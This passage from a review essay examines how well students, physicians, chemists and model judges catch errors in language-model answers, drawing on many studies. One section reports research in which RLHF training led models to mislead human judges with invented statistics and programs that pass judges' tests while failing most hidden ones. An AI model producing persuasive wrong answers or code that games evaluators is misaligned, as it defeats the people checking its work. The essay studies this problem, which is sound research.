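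The pattern also has an exception on MATH500, where Llama 4 Maverick had the highest v_bal (0.833) with an accuracy of 90.3%. The two most accurate models there had a v_bal below 0.57, but they gave only three or four wrong answers in 200, far too few for a reliable score. The MMLU result is more reliable because DeepSeek-V3 gave about 33 wrong answers on that benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in more formal language or more briefly. None of these changes consistently raised v_bal, and all three lowered it on grade-school arithmetic problems. In mathematics, comparing the explanation with other attempts at the same question and rewriting it to point out where they disagreed raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. Readers seem to need new information about the answer more than clearer prose.

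### Engineering students at Duke

The most encouraging evidence about readers comes from Deutsch and Oca (2026), *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. They measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made errors on two standard tests of physics concepts, then asked engineering students to judge some of its solutions.

Deutsch and Oca gave the model screenshots of 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, which covers basic Newtonian mechanics, and 26 from the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism. They asked each question 100 times in separate conversations, and the model could reply only with the letter of an option.

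| | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 26 |
| Average accuracy | 76.25% | 57.12% |
| Questions right in all 100 trials | 11 | 11 |
| Questions wrong in all 100 trials | 3 | 2 |

GPT-5.1 never got three of the mechanics questions right, and on two of them it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. On one of the electricity questions it never got right, it chose the same wrong option 87 times. Its scores are low for a model of its generation, perhaps because it had to read diagrams from images and couldn't write out its working in the reply. They are weak evidence of how well it answers typed questions.

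In the survey, 38 students judged four solutions, each with an answer and a brief rationale. The students had all taken or were taking a relevant course, and they were instructed not to use AI tools.

| Solution | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

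The students accepted 6 of the 76 wrong solutions (7.9%) and rejected 16 of the 76 right ones (21.1%). Deutsch and Oca nevertheless conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" such errors. They also state in one sentence of their results that the students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but their figures show the reverse, as they acknowledge in their discussion.

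Both wrong solutions came from questions on which GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in most of its trials. Asking the model again would usually not have revealed the errors that these students caught.

With a more accurate model, however, their caution would lead them to reject many more right answers than wrong ones. If a model gave 1,000 answers and 950 were right, students with the same two rates would catch 46 of the 50 errors but reject 200 right answers. The 7.9% might also be quite different for other questions, because the survey included only two wrong solutions. Students may have been more alert to errors than usual because the survey included a question about how confident they were in their ability to detect AI errors.

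Students who used AI more frequently tended to give fewer correct verdicts (a correlation of −0.36). Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy at detecting errors, but the score counts verdicts on all four solutions, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right answers. Heavy users may have accepted more wrong solutions, rejected more right ones, or both. The correlation also doesn't show that using AI made students worse judges, since those who find physics difficult may use it more.

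Students who were more confident in their ability to spot AI errors also tended to do worse, although this result is weaker (correlation −0.30, p = 0.066). In several of the six cases where a wrong answer was accepted, confidence was high. A reader's confidence therefore isn't a good guide to which answers need checking.

### What explanations do to readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how longer explanations affected 301 adults in the United States. Participants read answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models.

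Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Participants saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" for some questions, and also a short or long explanation for others. They were more confident that the answer was right when the text was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the statement alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

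An explanation can be a poor guide even when the answer is correct. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but one short explanation gave the false reason that velocity is "conserved in collisions". Momentum is conserved, and the moving cart slows down when it picks up the other one. A reader who applied the explanation to another collision problem could get it wrong.

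Participants paid attention to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal probability, using "I am not sure" for less likely answers, people's estimates became more accurate. This works only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues tried something similar with three small models and found little benefit, because the models' confidence did not indicate which explanations needed a warning.

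Readers may be more likely to notice errors in medium-length explanations than in short or long ones. For *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's responses to 15 items based on a well-known test of critical thinking. Seven of the responses had planted errors. The estimated chance of catching an error was 25% for short responses, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. Each length had only two or three wrong responses on average, so the advantage of medium length may come from the particular items.

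The low detection rates are more striking because a careful reader could in principle have noticed the errors without any specialist knowledge. Friedman and colleagues left the model's reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion, so the last line no longer followed from the text above it. The longest response was 150 words, yet people with analytical jobs missed about half of these errors or more. They accepted correct responses 71% to 81% of the time.

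Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to real questions from the JEE Advanced, a very hard entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The participants mostly couldn't solve the questions themselves. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. There were five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

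| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The participants accepted about half of the wrong answers, whatever they were shown. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. That conclusion is too strong for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The full reasoning seems to have helped people recognize some right answers, but not wrong ones.

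Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they were given arguments on both sides, which makes sense because they had a reason to doubt the answer. But each percentage is based on only about 100 verdicts, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance. Even if the drop is real, readers would still accept nearly half of the wrong answers.

People also misjudged which explanations had helped them. When participants rated the model's full reasoning as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and their verdicts were 56% accurate, compared with 67% when they rated it as unhelpful. Confusing reasoning often went with a wrong answer, so trouble following it was a useful sign that the answer might be wrong.

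### Training models to please readers

Wrong answers may be convincing because developers train models to be convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of responses, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model so that its responses get high predicted ratings. If people give high ratings to wrong answers that look right, this process can reward the model for looking right.

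Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For the programs, they simulated human approval with a couple of simple tests. People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

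The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their errors much harder to catch. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one method of predicting ratings, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they did not seem to be trying less hard.

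Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. One argument included made-up economic statistics, which the judge cited as a reason to agree. After training, the programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on running simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program had passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the judges' first test.

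Later work has considerably weakened this evidence. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) found serious problems in the original study's code. The training set-up cut the reading passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted ratings did not see the passage. The language model therefore had no way to learn the right answer and could improve its score only by arguing better.

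Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. But they reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters often can't check long texts either. The 2024 results may therefore show what happens when neither the model nor its rater can find the right answer, but they are weak evidence about ordinary training.

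Wen and colleagues also found that models misled people far less often when training rewarded correct answers directly. Developers now train reasoning models partly on problems with known solutions, so those models may mislead people less than the ones in the 2024 experiments. But Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect when they followed another small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training on arithmetic problems. After a stage that used preferences between responses, its accuracy rose from 66% to 82%. Raters also saw the model's explanations for wrong answers they had first accepted without one, and the share they then rejected fell from 72% to 60%. Some of that fall may be because the questions the model still got wrong were harder.

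In another early example, Kabir and colleagues (2024) studied ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. As Deutsch and Oca summarize the results, more than half of the answers were wrong, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. Participants often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional. Models have since become much better at programming, so the proportion of wrong answers is out of date, but nothing in the later experiments suggests that people have improved as much at noticing errors.

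### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Whether readers know how to solve the problem best explains the different results. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar each question was before showing them the model's answer. Among those who saw no explanation, verdicts were 80% accurate when participants said they knew the answer immediately. Verdicts were 47% accurate both when participants thought they might solve the problem given time and when they couldn't solve it. The 80% is a rough figure because participants knew few of the answers, but it is close to the accuracy of the students at Duke, who judged answers to short questions on material they had studied.

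In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), 102 physics students rated a mixture of flawed ChatGPT responses and sample solutions written by the researchers. On the hardest question, about fluid dynamics, which most of the students had not seen before, they rated one of ChatGPT's responses as highly as the sample solution.

People with a background in the subject can still miss wrong answers. Krupp, Steinert and Kiefer-Emmanouilidis (2023), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, had 27 people with a background in physics solve exercises with ChatGPT's help. Nearly half of their solutions were wrong answers that they believed were correct. They copied and pasted the text of 42% of their queries, which suggests that they often hadn't thought much about the problem before asking. ChatGPT was far weaker in 2023, so a similar group would now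 see fewer errors, but the errors might be harder to notice.

In 2023 and 2025, Talkington and Molzahn gave students in a Georgia Tech power engineering course flawed ChatGPT solutions to exam problems and asked them to find and correct the errors (*VArsity*, 2025). Most students found GPT-4's errors in 2023. In 2025, when the solution came from OpenAI's o1 model, 11 of 30 students found all three errors, 12 found one or two, and 7 found none. The problems were not identical in the two years, which may explain part of the difference.

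The 2025 problem was about reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current circuit without doing useful work. The load's reactive power could range from −36 to 60 units. Students had to choose two fixed corrections, one for when a switch was open and one for when it was closed, to minimize the largest amount of reactive power left over.

ChatGPT's answer used corrections that cancelled the load exactly at the two ends of the range, −36 and 60. This leaves 48 units uncancelled when the load is at 12, although the choice sounds sensible. Cancelling the load exactly at −12 and 36 instead leaves at most 24 units. The arithmetic was mostly right, and the answer included the claim that "one cannot do better" with these components. To find the error, a student had to question the design as well as check the calculations.

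The students were mostly final-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students who knew that ChatGPT's solution contained errors. One student solved the problem without looking at the solution, got the same wrong answer, and didn't know what to do next. Solving a problem independently is usually a good check, but it fails if the reader is prone to the same mistake.

Readers who can't follow a solution don't always accept it. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026), trainee physics teachers attempted a problem about the electric field of a charged rod and then read correct AI solutions to it. No trainee accepted a solution after a first reading. Those who had solved the problem fully or in part could check the physics and mathematics. Others withheld judgment because they couldn't follow the mathematics. That is sensible, but readers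 who do this still have no answer and need someone who can check the solution.

The third premise is therefore weak for short questions on familiar material, where students can catch most errors if they look for them. It is much stronger for long or unfamiliar problems. The JEE Advanced participants accepted about half of the wrong answers, and nearly a quarter of the Georgia Tech students found no errors in a solution they knew was flawed. People are also most likely to ask a model about problems they can't solve themselves.

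Readers probably accept a larger share of wrong answers in everyday use than in these experiments. Most participants saw about as many wrong answers as right ones, and many had a reason to be suspicious or were paid for correct verdicts. Someone whose model is right 95% of the time has less reason to read each answer closely.

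## Whether experts are better judges than the model

Sending a doubtful answer to an expert is useful only if the expert judges it well, so the fourth premise is that experts catch errors and do more good than harm. The strongest objection is that some models now solve exam problems more reliably than the people who would check them, so an expert who overrules the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. In theoretical physics, for example, models have corrected the people who set the questions.

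### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Many contributors changed some parameters of a problem from one of their recent papers, so that nobody could look up or guess the new answer. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but an expert in a neighboring specialty would need considerably longer. The answers were numerical, so graders did not have to decide whether two formulas were equivalent.

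With web search and the ability to run its own code, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right. Its score was lower at first because its answers to several other problems didn't match the specialists' solutions. When the team re-examined these cases and consulted the specialists, it found subtle errors in the original solutions. The corrected solutions all matched the model's answers.

Even the one remaining failure is debatable. The problem shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their solution involves "some play on the terms" in the question, and none of the five models they tested found it. Deferring to the specialist in every disagreement would have made several right answers wrong and corrected at most one.

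These results have some weaknesses. Each model attempted each problem only once in each setting. A specialist's error would probably have gone unnoticed if the model had made the same one, and shared errors are more likely because some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. Chandra and colleagues also graded only the final answers, so the 98% doesn't show how often the working was sound.

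### When overruling the model does harm

Let q be the probability that the model is right. As before, d and h are the shares of wrong and right answers that the checker rejects. Suppose that every rejection reverses the outcome, so a rejected wrong answer becomes right and a rejected right answer becomes wrong. Checking then corrects a share d(1 − q) of all answers and spoils a share hq. It helps only if

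d(1 − q) > hq, which is the same as q < d/(d + h).

The engineering students at Duke rejected 92% of wrong solutions and 21% of right ones. At those rates the limit is 0.92/1.13, or about 81%, so the students would do more harm than good by overruling a model more accurate than that. If a model is right 95% of the time, a checker who catches 90% of its errors has to reject fewer than 4.7% of its right answers to improve on the model's results. If the model is right 98% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra was on the physics problems, the checker has to reject fewer than 1.8%.

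When a checker is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, d equals 1 − h and the limit is d. Such a checker, if right 92% of the time, should therefore never overrule a model that is right 95% of the time, which is exactly what the objection claims.

However, the assumption that every rejection reverses the outcome is often false. When a question has many possible answers, rejecting a wrong one doesn't supply the right one, so checking is less useful than the formula predicts. But a rejection doesn't have to be final. The expert can compare their solution with the model's, find where the two differ, and ask a colleague if the matter is still unclear.

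Suppose that this second look corrects a share v of the rejected wrong answers and restores a share u of the rejected right ones. Checking then helps if

q < vd/(vd + (1 − u)h).

Suppose a second look corrects 80% of the wrong answers that the Duke students reject (v) and keeps 90% of the right answers they reject (u). Both figures are invented. The students' checking would then reduce errors as long as the model's accuracy was below 97%, up from 81% if their rejections simply overruled the model. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. If the students' rejections overruled the model, 204 answers would end up wrong. If their rejections led to a second look instead, 33 would, but somebody would have to recheck about 246 answers.

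*Humanity's Last Exam* reports an 18% expert disagreement rate for biology, chemistry and health questions, based on several reviewers and a reply from the question's author. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough. More than a quarter of the single objections therefore didn't hold up on further review, though authors have an interest in defending their own questions.

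When the model's accuracy is above the limit, an answer that the checker rejects is still more likely to be right than wrong. But the rejection raises the probability of an error whenever d is greater than h. This condition is much easier to meet than being a better judge than the model, and it is enough to justify a second look.

### Refuting an answer without solving the problem

Another problem with the objection is that an expert can often show that an answer is wrong without being able to find the right one. Someone who is worse than the model at solving problems is therefore not necessarily worse at checking the answers.

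An expert can show that an answer is wrong by finding a counterexample. Suppose a model states that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n. This is true for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tried the first few dozen values would be reassured. A mathematician would probably try n = 41, because all three terms are then multiples of 41. The result is 1,763, which is 41 × 43. The mathematician needs a sense of where to look, but not a theory of which formulas produce primes. First Proof's referees also used a counterexample to reject a lemma in the coin problem.

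Another way to check an answer is to test it in a limiting case. Two masses, m₁ and m₂, hang from a string over a light, frictionless pulley, and a model gives their acceleration as g(m₁ − m₂)/m₁, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula gives zero when the masses are equal, which is correct. When m₂ is zero it gives g, which is also correct because m₁ falls freely. But as m₁ shrinks toward zero, the formula gives an acceleration without limit, although m₂ should fall at g. The denominator should be m₁ + m₂. A checker who tried only the first two cases could easily have passed the formula.

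People can sometimes show that an answer is wrong by checking its units, even when the problem is much too hard for them to solve. For example, the energy of a large explosion in air is roughly ρR⁵/t², where ρ is the density of the air and R is the radius of the blast wave at time t. Deriving this properly requires the theory of shock waves, but anyone with school physics can work out that its units are kg·m²/s², the units of energy. If a model gave ρR⁴/t² instead, the units would be those of force, so the answer could not be right.

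Finally, an expert can look at the source the model relied on. One TheoPhysEval problem asks for the Page time of a black hole (roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing) in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the downloadable model GLM 5.3 both used the paper's formulas without adapting them. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do the new calculation correctly, but someone who knew the subject could have noticed much sooner that the formulas were for the wrong number of dimensions. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its initial data from a relevant paper even though the question specified different data.

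A valid refutation is especially useful when the model is usually right, because it can't apply to a right answer. This keeps h close to zero, apart from slips by the checker. Other people can also verify the refutation. If an expert says only "I got something else", it is unclear who made the mistake, and in TheoPhysEval it was often the expert.

However, an answer can pass these tests and still be wrong. A formula that is too large by a factor of two has the right units and may behave correctly in every limit. The best models' remaining errors are probably harder to catch this way than the four-dimensional error. For example, Opus 5.5 reached a wrong conclusion about how quickly an infinite series converges. To catch an error like that, someone has to re-derive the result or read the argument line by line.

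### How often experts agree

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of how often six annotators agreed when judging 18 model solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Judgment | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 86% |
| Which step contains the first error | 43% |
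| The same, allowing a difference of one step | 64% |

If the annotators were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, 86% agreement would mean each was right about 92% of the time. Their true accuracy could be lower, since people with similar training may share mistakes. Even 92% is too low for one annotator to overrule a model that is right 95% of the time.

The low agreement on the exact step is more of a problem than it looks, because an objection is much easier to verify when it names the faulty step. Part of the disagreement was over whether to count it as an error when a model tried an approach and then abandoned it, as models often do. For the main study, Yeadon and colleagues decided to count only false claims as errors.

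That study covered 237 solutions by three leading models. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained an error in the reasoning. This is the clearest case for having experts read the working, but the 16% figure is uncertain because the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24.

Reviewers seem to agree more when they are asked narrower questions. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked models' answers to Brazilian university entrance questions against a list of yes-or-no criteria and agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgments. But someone who knows the answer has to write the criteria first, so the method is more useful for marking exams than for checking the answer to a new question.

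### Inside and outside the expert's field

Expertise can be very narrow. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked eight chemists and several models which feature of a molecule or reaction best explains an observed effect. The questions were multiple choice, with answers taken from published papers. On 600 of them, the chemists averaged 73.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 76.7%, so the model looks like a slightly better judge than the average expert.

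The comparison is very different when it accounts for specialties. Chen and colleagues examined the answers of one chemist, a faculty member with more than 15 years of experience in organic and medicinal chemistry. He had noted which questions fell outside his main research area. The counts below are calculated from their figures.

| | Inside his field | Outside his field |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 230 | 100 |
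| Only the chemist right | 90 | 10 |
| Only GPT-5.4 right | 10 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Total questions | 340 | 260 |

If the chemist's answer had replaced the model's whenever they differed, he would have corrected 90 answers in his own field of chemistry and made 10 correct ones wrong. On chemistry questions outside that field, he would have corrected 10 and made 120 wrong. His checking would therefore improve the model's results only in his own field, and someone from outside chemistry might not be able to tell which questions belong to it.

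This result comes from only one chemist, who may have been more likely to label a question as outside his field if he found it hard. He also answered the questions himself instead of judging the model's answers, so he could not be persuaded by a good explanation or misled by a bad one. The difference is large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

Several experts together did much better than one. At least five of the eight chemists independently chose the correct answer on 94% of the questions. If an editor rejected any answer of GPT-5.4's that fewer than five of the chemists had chosen, the editor would catch at least 125 of the model's 140 errors and reject 21 of its 460 right answers. However, few people can get eight chemists to answer a question.

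### Physicians who received wrong advice

The best controlled evidence on experts who see a model's answer before deciding comes from medicine. It is less encouraging than the chemistry results, although most of the models in these studies are now old.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult advice from GPT-4o, and for half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Around 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

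Physicians with sound advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large, nearly 30 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It does show that physician review doesn't remove all the errors, even when the physicians have been trained to look for them.

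Experienced people are less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but they can still be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

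Physicians can also benefit from a model and still check it poorly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports on 46 dermatology physicians who answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answers and citations from CORA, a system that searches medical texts, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

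But the study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by copying its answer every time. They ended up right on 31 of the 92 cases CORA got wrong, and wrong on 67 of the 644 it got right. If those rates held for other models, physicians would improve on a model's answers only when its accuracy was below about 76%.

The final answers could have been right much more often, since either the physician or CORA was right at the start in 692 cases (94%). The physicians got many of these wrong because they settled the disagreement alone and immediately, sometimes accepting CORA's answer when it was wrong and often rejecting it when it was right. A second look at each disagreement might have corrected many of these errors.

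The citations seemed to help in some cases and hurt in others. When a physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who were already unsure of themselves may have been more willing to see support. Still, checking whether a source appears to support an answer is clearly a weaker test than checking whether the source's conditions match the question.

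The physician Sam Ashoo (2026) draws a related distinction in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* Checking an answer, Ashoo writes, means checking that the sources contain the information claimed, that the model has interpreted them properly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the particular patient. The first check is easy, but an answer that passes it can still fail the last, which can take as much work as reaching a conclusion from scratch. Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study of simulated encounters in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o.

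Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning can help physicians check its answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses and more than 90% of the right ones. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed at least 63% of the wrong ones. Explanations helped more here than in most of the studies of non-experts, perhaps because radiologists know enough to notice when a step doesn't fit the image.

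Even so, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. In the step-by-step format, it was right on 80% of cases. Radiologists who rejected 70% of its errors and fewer than 10% of its right answers were still less accurate, though the simple formula predicts they would beat it. This is because rejecting a wrong diagnosis is easier than finding the right one. The figures imply that they corrected at most about half of the wrong diagnoses they rejected.

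*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians diagnosed better with a model than with conventional resources, but the two together did not necessarily beat the model alone. Sometimes physicians have little to contribute. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of cases. The researchers had picked complex cases on which their own model also did badly, so neither the physicians nor the model would have been a safe authority.

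### Which expert checks add information

A check adds information if the expert rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. The next table applies the rates from the chemistry and radiology studies to a model that is right 95% of the time. Its last column gives the chance that an answer is wrong after the expert has rejected it, compared with 5% before the check. A single chemist counts as rejecting the model's answer if they chose a different one, and the panel of chemists counts as rejecting it if fewer than five of them chose it.

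| Checker | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Chance that a rejected answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist in his own field | 90–100% | 4% | 53–56% |
| Same chemist outside his field | 25–100% | 55% | 2–9% |
| Panel of eight chemists | 89–100% | 5% | 51–54% |
| Radiologists reading step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6–9% | 28–38% |

The ranges for the chemists are wide because, when a chemist and the model both got a question wrong, they may or may not have chosen the same wrong option. The last column is probably optimistic, since the rates come from older models that made more errors, and a better model's errors may be harder to catch.

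When a specialist disagrees with the model, the chance that the model's answer is wrong rises from one in twenty to about even. That is an excellent reason to reopen the question, but not to overrule the model. Disagreement from an expert working outside their own field is almost uninformative, and could even be slight evidence that the answer is right. An expert from a neighboring field should therefore look for a refutation, such as a failed limiting case, instead of giving an opinion on the answer, because a refutation's validity doesn't depend on who found it.

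An expert's approval is weaker evidence than it seems if the expert has read the model's answer first. The physicians in these studies often followed wrong advice, and a physician who switches to the model's answer leaves no record of having disagreed. It seems better for experts to write down their own answer, or at least an outline of their approach, before seeing the model's, and to keep both on record if they differ. CORA's users gave their own answers first, but the study then let each of them resolve any disagreement with the model's answer alone.

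How to respond when an expert rejects an answer also depends on the model's accuracy. If a model is right 98% of the time and a specialist has the chemist's rates, only about three in ten rejected answers will be wrong. In TheoPhysEval, however, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only 27 of the 50 problems with web search. If a specialist with the same rates checked a model of that accuracy, about 95% of the rejected answers would be wrong. The expert could then overrule the model, though someone would still have to find the right answer.

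## Whether machines can do the checking

A specialist's objection is good evidence that an answer is wrong, but most people don't have a specialist to ask. The fifth premise is that no automatic check works as well as a specialist. That premise is false for some mathematics, where a program can now verify a whole proof, but true for most other questions.

### Language models as judges

The easiest automatic check is to give a second language model the question and the answer, and ask whether the answer is right. This needs no answer key, so it works on new questions. But if the second model says the answer is right, that shows only that it found no error, and it may miss an error for the same reason the first model made it.

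Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tested language models as judges on 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, in subjects from mathematics to history. Several models attempted the questions, and a judge checked each answer in three stages. First, it inferred the question from the answer and compared it with the real one. Then it looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally it decided whether the answer was correct and complete. It repeated each stage three times, and an answer had to pass every time.

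The judge passed 144 answers in all. People could check 91 of them and found only 10 correct. A common fault was citing references that don't exist. The judge missed these, although a reader with no knowledge of the subject could have caught them by looking up the references.

Part of the problem is that almost all the answers were wrong. Nie and colleagues also tried various judges on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam and compared the verdicts with the answer key. Their percentages imply that 65 of the answers were right and give the counts below for a lenient judge and a strict one.

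| Judge | Right answers passed (of 65) | Wrong answers passed (of 435) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simply asked for a verdict | 59 | 386 |
| Two models, three stages each, both must agree | 16 | 24 |

The strict judge's verdicts were 85.4% accurate, but rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate. Only 40% of the answers it passed were right. If 2% of all the answers had been right, a judge with the same error rates would have passed about 5 right answers and 54 wrong ones in every 1,000, which is close to what happened with the unsolved questions.

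By the same arithmetic, a strict judge looks much better when the model is usually right. Of 1,000 answers from a model with 95% accuracy, this judge would pass about 234 right answers and 3 wrong ones. An expert would still have to read the other 763. Even these figures are probably optimistic. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to solve problems and to judge solutions. The judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the solvers got stronger, and recognized a smaller share of right answers as the problems got harder.

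### Letting the judge ask questions

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had the judging model, the verifier, question the answering model, the prover. The prover gives an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or pick the weakest claim and ask the prover to defend it. The verifier has at most 12 turns. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

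With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, this procedure accepted 52% of the answers to 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the accepted answers, 59% matched the answer key, compared with 31% of the rest. The verdict is informative, but the verifier accepted about two in five of the wrong answers and did not accept a third of the right ones.

Faulty answer keys make these figures hard to interpret. Only a third of the accepted physics answers matched the key, but many of the exam's physics questions are defective. Better keys could raise the accuracy of the accepted answers, the others, or both, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than 28 points. The result for the unsolved questions doesn't have this problem, because people judged those answers directly.

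The gap also varied a lot by subject. In mathematics, 77% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 28% of the rest. In engineering, the accepted answers were less accurate than the others (31% against 56%), though that subject had only 25 questions.

With a weaker pair of models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted answers were right less often than the others across the whole exam (15% versus 22%). Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims on subjects it had some knowledge of and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. They describe such a collapse in the gap between the two rates as a warning that needs no answer key, but calculating the gap requires one. Someone with a single new question can't tell whether the verifier is able to evaluate the answer.

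Cross-examination catches some errors that asking the same question repeatedly misses. On 12 GPQA Diamond questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer in all eight attempts, and the verifier did not accept 8 of those 12 answers.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained small models on invented facts and then on changed versions of them. The models gave the new answer when asked a question, but confirmed both the new and the old when asked to verify an answer. A model used to check factual answers could therefore approve a medical guideline that has since changed.

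### Model judges and expert marks on proofs

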